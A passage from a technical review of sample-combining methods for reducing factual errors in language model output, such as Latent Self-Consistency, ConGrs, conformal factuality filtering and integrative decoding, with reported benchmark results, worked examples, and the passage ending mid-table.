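Wu and colleagues tested several measures on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one by GPT-4, and the score is based on how often the judge prefers the new answer. Using 30 samples from each of five Llama models, Wu and colleagues found the following average changes from greedy decoding.

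| Similarity measure | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Prometheus, a small judge model | +3.6 |
| BERTScore, which compares words in context | +1.5 |
| ROUGE-1, shared words | +1.3 |
| SFR-Embedder, whole-text embeddings | −1.4 |

The same Prometheus model gained only 1.7 points when it scored each answer on its own, so about half of its improvement seems to have come from comparing the samples. In a separate test on two Llama 3.1 models, Prometheus gained an average of 4.9 points and universal self-consistency gained 2.4. Selecting with the embeddings did worse than not selecting. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the embeddings missing small differences between similar texts. A different embedding model did improve on greedy decoding, so the result depends on the embedding model.

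AlpacaEval includes some factual questions, but its score reflects which answer a judge prefers, not how many claims are true. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a system built at Meta for legal and privacy work. The system's similarity score typically gives 60% of the weight to embeddings and 40% to a form of ROUGE based on matching words in the same order. In Meta's internal version, four models each answer at four temperatures from 0 to 0.75, producing 16 candidates. If even the best candidate has a low average similarity, the system flags the question as ambiguous instead of answering it.

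Fang and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, on a legal benchmark and on Meta's own data, and report that it significantly outperformed universal self-consistency. In preference comparisons, 81% of its suggestions beat answers written by people. Their mathematical guarantee, however, like the support score, depends on the assumption that false answers seldom form a large majority.

### Training a model to recognise agreement

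Oh and Lee's own method, Latent Self-Consistency, uses a similarity measure trained specifically to find the majority answer. After the model finishes an answer, the program adds six special "summary tokens", has the model process them, and averages its internal representations of those tokens to get one vector, or list of numbers, for the whole answer. This adds less than 1% to the running time because the model has already processed the rest of the text.

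Only the six tokens need training, not the model itself. Oh and Lee used maths, trivia and exam questions, and labelled each training answer by its conclusion. Training moved the vectors of two answers closer together if their conclusions matched and further apart if they differed. If this works, two answers that reach the same conclusion by different reasoning should end up with similar vectors.

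To score answer $i$, the method computes its cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ to every other answer $j$. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \exp\left(\frac{S_{ij}}{0.5}\right)$$

The exponential gives close matches extra weight. Suppose one answer has similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 to the other four, while another has 0.5 to all of them. Both average 0.5, but the first scores 3.6 and the second 2.7. The method therefore ranks an answer that belongs to a tight group above one that is moderately similar to all the others. An optional step estimates the size of the largest group and compares each answer with only that many of its nearest neighbours.

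Oh and Lee tested Latent Self-Consistency on factual questions. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, a single sample from Llama 3.1 8B was right 62.4% of the time. Universal self-consistency raised this to 70.1%, ordinary voting to 72.7% and Latent Self-Consistency to 74.1%. The comparison favours their method a little, because its training data included TriviaQA. With Llama 3.3 70B, all three selection methods were within 0.2 points of each other.

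TruthfulQA was not in the training data. The table gives the results for its free-form questions. GPT-4.1 judged truthfulness and identified the most common of the ten answers.

| Result on TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truthful answers** | | | |
| Single sample | 39.9% | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| Universal self-consistency | 44.2% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Latent Self-Consistency | 43.5% | 44.9% | 48.8% |
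| **Picked the most common answer** | | | |
| Random choice | 73.7% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Universal self-consistency | 81.0% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Latent Self-Consistency | 93.0% | 94.0% | 94.1% |

Latent Self-Consistency was much better than universal self-consistency at finding the most common answer, but this did little for truthfulness. Universal self-consistency was slightly more truthful with both Llama models, though all the gaps between the two methods were under two points and could be partly chance. The optional step raised Latent Self-Consistency's truthfulness to 44.4% with the smaller Llama model and 49.3% with the larger one, where it was still less truthful than universal self-consistency.

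Oh and Lee argue that universal self-consistency sometimes departs from the majority because the model reasons its way to a more accurate answer. A model asked only about consistency may therefore also do some fact-checking. Their own method follows the majority more closely, which helps little on questions designed to attract a popular wrong answer.

Latent Self-Consistency provides the confidence score that universal self-consistency lacks. The average gap between that score and the actual accuracy was 0.05 on TriviaQA but 0.22 on TruthfulQA. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so people who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use it.

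### Finding the largest cluster

Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, tried to get similar results without training. Their method, Embedding-Based Agreement, uses an existing model to turn each sample into an embedding, then groups the embeddings into clusters. It chooses the number of clusters by checking how well each possible grouping separates the samples. The method treats the largest cluster as the majority and returns the sample closest to its centre.

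Picking the centre of the largest cluster can give a different result from picking the sample closest to all the others. If six samples give one answer and four give another, the most central point of the whole set could lie between the two groups, while the centre of the largest cluster should lie among the six. The benefit of clustering depended on the model. On maths problems with 256 samples, picking the answer nearest the overall centre was as accurate as clustering for Llama 3.1 8B (63.9%), but clustering was more accurate for Qwen3 8B (89.9% against 85.3%).

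Ontalvilla and colleagues tested the method on code, maths and news summaries. The scores below are percentages of correct answers for code and maths, and ROUGE-1 for summaries.

| Task and model | Random sample | Universal self-consistency, 8 samples | Embedding-Based Agreement, 8 samples | Embedding-Based Agreement, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
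| Code, Qwen3 8B | 83.5 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 88.1 |
| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 | 59.7 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| Maths, Qwen3 8B | 84.5 | 88.3 | 87.8 | 89.9 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 30.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen3 8B | 27.8 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 28.2 |

With eight samples, neither clustering nor universal self-consistency was consistently better on code and maths. Clustering's advantage was that it could use many more samples, whereas universal self-consistency could fit only 8 maths solutions from Qwen or 16 from Llama in its prompt. On summaries, universal self-consistency did slightly worse than picking at random, and clustering gained less than a point even with 256 samples.

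None of these tasks checks facts about the world. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a maths problem has one correct answer, so a whole sample can be right or wrong. The results don't show whether the central biography in a set has fewer false claims than the others. Ontalvilla and colleagues list long-form writing among the areas that still need testing.

### When similar wording hides different facts

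Similarity measures can also favor answers that match in style but not in facts. An embedding model may give two biographies with the same structure and tone nearly identical embeddings, even if one gives Aarhus as the birthplace and the other Odense. The embedding of a third biography that gives Aarhus in very different words may be far from both.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that selecting the sample most similar to the others in several cases produced a wrong number or name even though most of the samples had the correct one. They drew 100 translations of each sentence, between German and English, and measured similarity with COMET, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. One German sentence said that a musician called Green had left a band in 1970, but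 the selected translation said 1980.

They then counted the errors in numbers across about 2,000 sentences. When the selection used simple measures of shared words or characters, 4.4% to 4.6% of the numbers were wrong. The error rate was 7.2% with one version of COMET and 16.6% with a newer version. The neural measures generally matched human ratings of translations better, but they gave too little weight to a changed digit. Retraining COMET on examples with altered numbers and names helped only partly.

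Ontalvilla and colleagues' maths results are consistent with this. With 256 samples from Llama 3.1 8B, clustering the full solutions gave an accuracy of 63.9%. Clustering only the final answers raised it to 69.2%, and an ordinary vote on those answers reached 71.9%. The embeddings of full solutions also reflected wording and the order of the reasoning, which made agreement on the final answer harder to detect. The same fix isn't available for biographies, because they have no final answer to extract.

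Bertsch and colleagues warn more generally that selection inherits the biases of whatever measure it uses. For instance, choosing translations with BLEU, a common measure of shared phrases, favours shorter sentences. On a factual question, this kind of bias could make a method look more precise only because it tends to choose answers with fewer claims.

### The selected sample keeps its own errors

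*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out that there is no practical way to average raw text, so minimum Bayes risk decoding has to pick one of its samples. Even with a perfect similarity measure, it can do no better than the best of them. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) notes that even the most consistent response can contain a false detail to which the model assigns a very high probability.

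Suppose a model writes eight biographies of the same person, each with 35 claims, and each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false. The average biography then contains 3.5 false claims. A perfect selector, which always picked the one with the fewest false claims, would reduce this to about 1.2, but it would find a completely accurate biography only 18% of the time. Real selectors would do worse because they can't reliably tell which claims are false. Errors that recur across samples would worsen even the perfect selector's results, because every candidate would contain them.

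Choosing one sentence at a time avoids part of this limit. In *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024), Malon and Zhu had a model write five versions of the first sentence, kept the one whose words appeared most often in the others, and had the model continue from it with five versions of the next sentence. The finished text could so combine sentences from different samples.

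Malon and Zhu tested this on news summaries, where the facts to check are in the article. In one set of summaries by Llama 2, human raters found no error in 74.7% of the sentences from their method, compared with 69.0% for beam search, which looks for a highly probable text by keeping several partial versions as it writes. On a second set, the two were almost level, at 74.1% and 73.9%. When they picked sentences from five complete summaries instead of continuing from each chosen sentence, an automatic measure of consistency with the article fell from 0.62 to 0.51 on the first set. Even in the better version, each sentence came from a single sample, so a true claim and a false one in the same sentence had to be kept or dropped together.

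## How can agreed claims be assembled into a new answer?

Assembly methods split the samples into claims and write a new answer from the claims that agree, rather than selecting text from one sample at a time. The new answer can be more accurate than any of the samples and can also cover more. However, assembly requires a series of extra steps, and a language model usually performs most of them and can get any of them wrong.

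### The pipeline, step by step

Most assembly methods follow the same five steps. For the three Marven biographies, they work like this:

1. **Split.** A model lists the atomic claims in each sample, which gives seven claims from Sample 1, seven from Sample 2 and six from Sample 3.
2. **Match.** It merges claims that mean the same thing, which reduces the 20 claims to ten.
3. **Score.** It checks each of the ten against every sample to get a support score.
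4. **Filter.** A program drops the claims that score below a threshold.
5. **Rewrite.** A model turns the remaining claims into prose.

With three samples there are only three useful thresholds.

| Threshold | True claims kept | False claims kept | Precision | Recall@8 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 5 | 1 | 83% | 63% | 0.71 |
| 3/3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 38% | 0.50 |

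The strictest threshold gives lower precision than the middle one because it drops two correct claims, Aarhus and 1901, but keeps a false one, the Linden Medal. The loosest threshold produces a biography that lists two different cities as Marven's birthplace.

The result also depends on which samples supply the claims. If the program filters only Sample 2 at a threshold of 2/3, five claims remain and four are true. Aarhus can't be among them because Sample 2 gives Odense instead. Pooling the claims from all three samples recovers it.

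### Pooling sentences to cover more

In *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) aimed to increase coverage, because deleting doubtful claims can improve only precision.

The method draws 50 samples. Splitting them all into claims with a language model would take a lot of computation, so the method works with whole sentences instead. A small model turns the sentences into embeddings, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. The method drops every cluster below a minimum size, takes the longest sentence from each remaining cluster, and has the language model combine those sentences into one answer.

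One test used QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists. Here the method treats each list item as a unit, so its effects on precision and recall are easy to see. The table gives the results for ChatGPT.

| Method | Items per answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 5.2 | 21.4% | 13.8% | 15.4% |
| Single sample, filtered by agreement | 3.6 | 24.2% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
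| Whole sample that agrees most with the rest | 9.0 | 20.7% | 19.2% | 18.1% |
| Atomic Self-Consistency | 7.1 | 23.0% | 20.5% | 19.5% |
| Pooled items, filtered by looking them up | 40.8 | 13.4% | 29.8% | 15.7% |

With the same 50 samples as evidence, filtering the pool instead of a single sample raised recall from 12.5% to 20.5% and lowered precision by about one percentage point. Surprisingly, agreement was a better filter than checking each item against retrieved passages, which let through far too many items. Even the best precision was only about 24%, so most of the listed items were wrong.

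On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct short answers, ChatGPT's responses contained 37.1% of the reference answers with a single sample and 44.1% with Atomic Self-Consistency. The responses became almost twice as long, and this measure doesn't count false statements, so some of the gain may come from writing more.

Using whole sentences can also bring in claims that only one sample supports. The second sentences of the first two Marven samples would probably form a cluster, and the rule would keep the longer one, "She studied mosses, led an expedition to Greenland and won the Linden Medal." The new biography would then include the Greenland expedition, which only one sample mentions. That claim is true, but the same rule would have kept the invented job in Uppsala if the sentence containing it had been longer.

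### Checking every fact against the other samples

Self-endorsement, the method of Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning*, works with smaller units and more checks. A model writes ten samples and lists the facts in each. It then takes one fact and one other sample at a time and judges whether the fact is true, false or inconclusive, assuming that the sample is correct. For fact $f$ from sample $i$, the endorsement score is

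$$g(f) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k \neq i} \mathbb{1}(\text{sample } k \text{ endorses } f)$$

This is a support score that leaves out the fact's own sample, so a claim found in only one sample scores 0.

The scores can guide selection or regeneration. Selection returns the sample whose facts have the highest average score. Regeneration discards low-scoring facts, removes near-duplicates by clustering, and asks the original question again with the remaining facts in the prompt as "knowledge from other sources". Wang, Song and colleagues compared the two methods on the 183 FActScore biographies.

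| Method | Llama 2 7B: precision | Facts per answer | Llama 2 70B: precision | Facts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 53.2% | 16.8 | 63.1% | 20.0 |
| Universal self-consistency | 53.5% | 15.9 | 61.6% | 20.4 |
| Self-endorsement, selection | 58.2% | 15.9 | 66.5% | 19.4 |
| Self-endorsement, regeneration | 67.7% | 14.9 | 73.1% | 18.3 |

Regenerated answers were slightly shorter, but multiplying precision by length suggests that the smaller model's true claims rose from about 9 to 10 per biography, while its false claims fell from about 8 to 5. Selecting from the same samples with the same scores helped much less. Two samples were enough to raise the larger model's precision to 70.4%.

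The best threshold depended on the model. The 7B model did best when all the other samples had to endorse a fact, and the 70B model did best at a threshold of 0.8. At full agreement, the 70B model had only 11.3 facts left to write from, compared with 16.7 for the 7B model. The smaller model probably endorsed facts too readily, since Wang, Song and colleagues found that it gave high scores to some false ones.

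Regeneration also lets the model add facts that no other sample supports, because the prompt provides the surviving facts as background without restricting the answer to them.

### Asking the model to find the common ground

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross*, reduced the pipeline to one prompt. Their method, fine-grained self-consistency, pastes the samples together and instructs the model to extract what most of them agree on, then write a final answer from it. The method doesn't use a list of claims, scores or a threshold. Two optional steps prepare the input. One removes the samples that share the fewest words with the rest, and the other groups similar samples and passes on one from each group.

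With five inputs, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 74.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 69.8% for a random sample and 70.5% for universal self-consistency. The gains on summaries were smaller. Wang, Li and colleagues didn't test factual biographies, though Cheng and colleagues later used both this method and self-endorsement as baselines for integrative decoding.

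One published example suggests that the model doesn't reliably count how many samples support each detail. Of five summaries of a news article about the tennis player Andy Murray's coming wedding, three gave the day as Saturday. The combined summary left out the day but kept "British No 1 and two-time Grand Slam champion", which appeared in only one of the five. This did little harm because both details fit the article, but in a biography written from memory, the method should treat a detail found in only one sample as suspect.

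### Ranking claims by their place in a graph

The uncertainty-aware decoding of Jiang and colleagues keeps the explicit steps. A model writes one answer by greedy decoding and four by sampling at temperature 1, then splits them into claims. It builds a combined list by adding a claim only if nothing already on the list entails it. It then scores each claim by its closeness centrality in the graph that links claims to the answers entailing them. When every node is reachable from every other, this is

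$$C(v) = \frac{|V|-1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of claims and answers together and $d(v,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest path between two of them. The program keeps the claims with the highest scores, and the model writes them up.

The Marven graph has 13 nodes, one for each of the three samples and ten claims. The four claims that appear in every sample each score 0.57. The birth year and Aarhus both have a support score of 2/3, but the birth year scores 0.48 and Aarhus 0.44 because the two samples that give the year contain more claims. Greenland and Odense tie at 0.39, so the scores don't distinguish the true claim from the false one. The Linden Medal still has the top score.

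With five answers, an ordinary support score has only five possible values, so a user has only five thresholds to choose from. Breaking ties by closeness gives the user many more.

Jiang and colleagues tested the full procedure with GPT-3.5-turbo on biographies of 180 people. Its precision was up to 18% higher than that of greedy decoding at the same number of claims. Closeness added only 2% to 4% over the best alternative score, so most of the gain came from filtering. Bouchard and colleagues also found almost no advantage for graph-based scores, so the choice of score probably matters less than the filtering and pooling. At 95% precision, though, closeness allowed 70% more true claims than the best alternative.

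Pooling claims from all five answers worked better when the final answer had to be long, but filtering only the greedy answer reached a higher peak precision, as expected from the voting arithmetic.

### Aligning the samples word by word

In *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025) used consensus graphs, or ConGrs, instead of splitting text into claims. A chat model's answers to one prompt often follow the same outline and reuse whole phrases, so the method lines up the samples, finds the wording they share, and uses a language model mainly to compare the passages in between.

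1. **Align the words.** The program uses the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare sequences such as proteins. It adds one sample at a time to a graph and looks for the best-scoring alignment, with 1 point for a matching word, −2 for a mismatch and −1 for a gap.
2. **Build the consensus nodes.** Each run of words that appears in every sample becomes one node.
3. **Build the disagreement nodes.** Between two consensus nodes, each sample has its own wording. GPT-4.1 mini compares these passages in pairs and groups those that mean the same thing. Each group becomes a node, with the longest passage as its text.
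4. **Apply the threshold.** The program moves through the graph in order and keeps every node whose share of the samples is at least $\tau$. With five samples, $\tau = 0.3$ requires two samples and $\tau = 0.5$ requires three.
5. **Rewrite.** GPT-4.1 mini repairs the grammar and removes repetition. If only a fragment is left, it returns "Abstain".

The first two Marven biographies align except at the birthplace and where one mentions Uppsala and the other Greenland. They share "Ilse Marven was a Danish botanist, born in", "in 1901. She studied mosses," and "and won the Linden Medal". Sample 3 aligns poorly with them because it puts "Danish botanist" before the name. An alignment has to preserve word order, so it can match the name or the description but not both.

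Real samples were usually similar enough to produce consensus nodes. Graphs built from five Qwen2.5-72B biographies of the same person had about seven consensus nodes on average, with an average of 7.7 words each, although 28% of these nodes contained only common words such as "in". The graphs for six of the 100 people had no consensus nodes.

The disagreement nodes averaged 25.7 words, long enough to hold several claims. Ghosh and colleagues also instruct the judge to treat two passages as equivalent if one contains only part of the other's information. The longest passage then represents the group, so if one sample said "born in Aarhus in 1901" and another said only "born in Aarhus", the year could be counted as supported by both.

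The final rewrite, however, changed very little. Ghosh and colleagues compared 100 biographies before and after it and found five claims lost, two altered and two added.

The main biography test covered 100 people, with five samples per person at a temperature of 0.9. FActScore here is the average precision of an answer.

| Model and method | FActScore | True claims | False claims | Share answered |
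|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | | | | |
| Average sample | 0.68 | 19.2 | 8.5 | 97% |
| ConGrs, $\tau = 0.3$ | 0.72 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 92% |
| ConGrs, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.80 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 85% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | | | | |
| Average sample | 0.64 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 59% |
| ConGrs, $\tau = 0.3$ | 0.83 | 22.2 | 2.7 | 46% |
| ConGrs, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.85 | 18.4 | 1.8 | 43% |
| **OLMo-2-32B** | | | | |
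| Average sample | 0.74 | 26.0 | 7.8 | 98% |
| ConGrs, $\tau = 0.3$ | 0.82 | 26.8 | 4.6 | 92% |
| ConGrs, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.86 | 18.7 | 2.8 | 83% |

For all three models, the new answers at the lower threshold contained more true claims and fewer false ones than an average sample. Prompting GPT-4o mini to write a consensus of the five texts, which is close to fine-grained self-consistency, raised Qwen's score only to 0.69. Atomic Self-Consistency reached 0.73, with 12.9 true claims, when it required three matching sentences, but Thirukovalluru and colleagues had designed it for 50 samples.

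The written summaries of these results are less reliable than the tables. The abstract gives the largest gain in precision over an average sample as 31%, and the introduction gives it as 56%. Llama's rise from 0.641 to 0.845 is a gain of 32%. Some smaller models improved by up to 46%, but the tables show no gain of 56%.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared ConGrs with uncertainty-aware decoding, using five samples for each of 25 people. ConGrs scored 0.62, with 19.0 true and 8.6 false claims per answer. Uncertainty-aware decoding scored 0.59, with 27.3 true and 20.8 false claims per answer. The two methods answered equally often, and ConGrs used less than a fifth as many tokens from the secondary model.

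This comparison doesn't establish that ConGrs writes better answers. Uncertainty-aware decoding produced, on average, eight more true claims and 12 more false ones, and it would score higher on a measure that rewards coverage. With a recall target of 32 true claims, for example, these averages give an F1 of roughly 0.70 for uncertainty-aware decoding and 0.61 for ConGrs. A stricter threshold would also have made the answers from uncertainty-aware decoding shorter and probably more precise, so comparing one setting of each method can't show which offers the better trade-off.

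### Declining to answer when the samples disagree

If few claims survive the filter, the sensible response may be to say nothing, but this complicates scoring. Jiang and colleagues give an answer with no claims a precision of 1 and count zero true claims for it, and Ghosh and colleagues adopted the same rule for comparing methods. Under this rule, a program that never answered would have perfect precision, and one that answered half the questions, with 60% of its claims true, would have a mean precision of 0.80.

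Abstaining raises the average score even when only the answered questions count, because the skipped questions are harder. For Qwen at $\tau = 0.5$, the original samples averaged 0.64 across all people, but 0.20 on the people ConGrs declined to describe. Dropping those people would raise the samples' average to about 0.72 without improving any biography. This gain of about 0.08 is roughly half of the difference between 0.64 and ConGrs's score of 0.80.

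A method should abstain on questions that nobody can answer correctly. Ghosh and colleagues took 500 such questions from the HALoGEN benchmark. Half have false premises; one might ask, for example, when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize. The other half ask for scientific references to support false statements. The table shows how often each method gave an answer, so lower is better.

| Method | False premises, Qwen2.5-72B | False premises, Llama-3.3-70B | References, Qwen2.5-72B | References, Llama-3.3-70B |
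|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sample | 25% | 62% | 76% | 28% |
| Prompted consensus | 33% | 70% | 33% | 29% |
| ConGrs, $\tau = 0.3$ | 14% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| ConGrs, $\tau = 0.5$ | 11% | 27% | 11% | 8% |

When the premise was false, prompting a model for a consensus made results worse, even though the prompt allowed it to abstain. ConGrs cut the number of answers by roughly half or more. For Qwen's references, the text describes a fall from 0.76 to 0.19 as an 86% improvement, but it is a 75% improvement. The 86% figure matches the fall to 0.11 at the higher threshold.

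A single answer from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did even better on the false premises, with an answer rate of 4%. On the references, its answer rate was 83%, worse than every method in the table. None of these questions should have been answered, so the test doesn't penalize refusing too much. That problem does show up in the biographies, where ConGrs with Llama described fewer than half of the people.

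### What the threshold trades away

Ghosh and colleagues varied the threshold on a separate set of 25 people, with ten samples from Qwen2.5-72B for each.

| Threshold $\tau$ | FActScore | True claims | False claims | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 20.8 | 30.4 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 13.9 | 4.8 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 11.9 | 2.2 | 80% |
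| 0.7 | 0.81 | 9.6 | 1.7 | 76% |

At a threshold of 0.1, a claim needs to appear in only one sample, so the answer includes nearly everything the model wrote, and most of it is false. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 removes about ten false claims and three true ones, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 removes half a false claim and more than two true ones. Beyond a certain point, a higher threshold mainly shortens the answer.

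Any agreement threshold can look bad when judged on one person's biography. Five of Qwen's biographies of the footballer Roman Pavlyuchenko gave five different dates of birth, all wrong, so almost any threshold would remove them. Four incorrectly said he began in Spartak Moscow's youth system, while three correctly said he moved to the London club Tottenham Hotspur in 2008. Any threshold high enough to remove the false claim about the youth system would also remove the correct transfer year.

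The best threshold also depends on how well known the subject is. For people whose Wikipedia pages get many views, even $\tau = 0.1$ added many true claims and very few false ones. For obscure people, a high threshold worked better.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

A user might prefer to choose an acceptable error rate and let the method find the threshold. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to limit how often a system errs.

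Suppose the labelled examples are nine biographies in which people have marked every claim as true or false. For each biography, the program finds the lowest safe threshold, meaning that this threshold and every stricter one leave only true claims. It sorts the nine results. For a permitted error rate $\alpha$ and $n$ examples, it uses the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $n = 9$, that is the eighth smallest. If a new biography is the same kind of case as the nine, its own safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth is therefore at least 80%, and in those cases every claim that survives is true. The guarantee is

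$$P(\text{every claim in the filtered answer is true}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the labelled prompts and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. Random draws from one collection of prompts satisfy this, but a threshold set on prompts about politicians isn't guaranteed to hold for prompts about botanists. The guarantee remains valid even if the scoring method is poor, though more claims are then deleted.

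Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim in a GPT-4 answer by how often it appeared in five other samples. They labelled 50 biographies themselves, checking the claims with Google. About 25% of the original biographies were free of false claims. Filtering out low-scoring claims raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims.

The 80% figure applies to whole answers, so up to one answer in five may still contain a false claim, with no indication of which ones. It is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half and set the threshold on one half, the share of correct answers in the other half varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

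An empty answer also counts as correct, which matters when the samples share mistakes. In the Marven biographies, the false claim about the Linden Medal has full support, so the only safe threshold deletes every claim. If two of the nine labelled biographies had contained such a claim, the eighth smallest threshold would have emptied every answer. Mohri and Hashimoto reduced this problem by using GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties between claims with equal support.

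The guarantee covers the list of claims, and extends to the final prose only if the rewrite neither adds nor removes claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that filtering often leaves an answer incomplete because claims depend on one another, and that having a model repair the text brings back the risk of invented claims. It proposes calibrating how the model samples its answers, so that no repair is needed.

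An average guarantee can also hide large differences between topics. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) set one threshold for questions about inventions and landmarks. The combined error rate met the target, but the answers about landmarks fell short of it while those about inventions exceeded it. They then trained a small network to adjust the threshold to each prompt, which brought both topics closer to the target and preserved the overall guarantee. Their scores came from token probabilities, but agreement scores should have the same problem, because the best ConGrs threshold varied greatly with a person's fame.

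In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on models given a reference text. Strict targets often produced empty or useless answers, and the guarantee failed when the new prompts differed from the labelled ones or contained distracting material. They recommend reporting how often an answer keeps at least one claim, and measuring accuracy only on those answers.

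### Making a claim vaguer instead of deleting it

Filters usually either keep a claim or drop it. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, add the option of making it less specific. For example, a model may have low confidence that Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897 but high confidence in the month or the year. Their method has the model write increasingly general versions of each low-confidence claim and rate its confidence in each, then keeps the most specific version that passes the confidence threshold.

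They tested the method on five models and two sets of long factual answers, measuring how much information the answers kept at each error rate. On a summary measure of this trade-off, the method scored up to 36% better than deleting claims, and it also beat a baseline that combined several samples.

Goren and colleagues used the model's stated confidence, but the method accepts other scores, and the support score would be a natural choice. Two Marven samples support "born in Aarhus" and one supports "born in Odense". All three entail "born in Denmark".

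## How does integrative decoding combine samples token by token?

Integrative decoding combines the samples while the model writes a new answer, without a list of claims. It uses one copy of the prompt for each sample. Cheng and colleagues presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

### From an objective to a rule

The derivation starts from the support score. For a possible answer $y$ and one sample $r_j$, let $\bar{f}(y, r_j)$ be the share of the answer's claims that the sample supports. Let $G(x, y)$ stand for what ordinary decoding tries to maximise, the log-probability of the answer given the prompt $x$. Cheng and colleagues want an answer that does well on both counts across all $k$ samples:

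$$H(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left[ \bar{f}(y, r_j) + \alpha \, G(x, y) \right]$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much fluency matters compared with agreement.

Maximising this directly would mean splitting every possible answer into claims and checking each claim against every sample. Cheng and colleagues replace the whole bracket with a quantity that the model computes anyway. They give it the prompt, then one sample, then the prompt again, and assume that

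$$\log p(y \mid [x; r_j; x]) \propto \bar{f}(y, r_j) + \alpha \, G(x, y)$$

The method assumes that language models tend to stay consistent with the text already in their context. If the attached biography gives Aarhus as the birthplace, a second attempt becomes more likely to give Aarhus too. The second attempt should also stay fluent, because the model is still predicting ordinary text.

Cheng and colleagues argue for this assumption but don't test it directly, and it can only be roughly true. An answer's log-probability is never above zero and usually falls with each added token, while agreement is a share between 0 and 1 whatever the answer's length. In a thousand-token answer, small differences in wording could change the log-probability far more than one false claim does.

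The actual inputs also add instructions to the repeated question. For the computer scientists' biographies, the model is told that some of the sample's information might be wrong and to extract what is correct. For LongFact, the model is asked to add more details. So in each copy the model is also being prompted to correct or elaborate on the sample, and some of the method's gains may come from that instead of from combining samples.

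With the assumption in place, the objective becomes a sum of log-probabilities, which breaks up token by token. Searching through every possible answer is still out of the question, so the method makes the best choice at each step:

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p(v \mid y_{<t}, [x; r_j; x])$$

Here $v$ ranges over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the new answer so far. In practice, it works like this:

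1. The model draws $k$ samples, normally at a temperature of 0.7.
2. A program builds $k$ inputs, each containing the prompt, one sample and the request to answer again.
3. The model processes all the inputs in one batch and gives a probability for every token after each of them.
4. The program adds up the $k$ log-probabilities for each token and appends the token with the highest total to every input.
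5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the chosen token is the one that ends the answer.

At each step, all the copies contain the same unfinished answer and differ only in the attached sample. Choosing one token at a time can miss a better answer that starts with a less likely word. Cheng and colleagues suggest beam search as a possible improvement.

A slide by Cheng and colleagues illustrates one step with a biography of Harry Potter. Two samples give his birth date as 31 July 1980, a third gives 28 May 1980, and a fourth gives only a year, 1981. When the new biography reaches "Born on", the method picks "July". In a plain support score, the fourth sample would count against July because it leaves out the month. In integrative decoding, the copy with that sample still has to predict a month, presumably from what the model learned in training, so an omission no longer has the same effect as a contradiction.

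### How one sample can veto a token

Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, which can give a different result from averaging them. Suppose three inputs give these probabilities to two possible next tokens, with the rest spread over many others.

| Token | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.064 |
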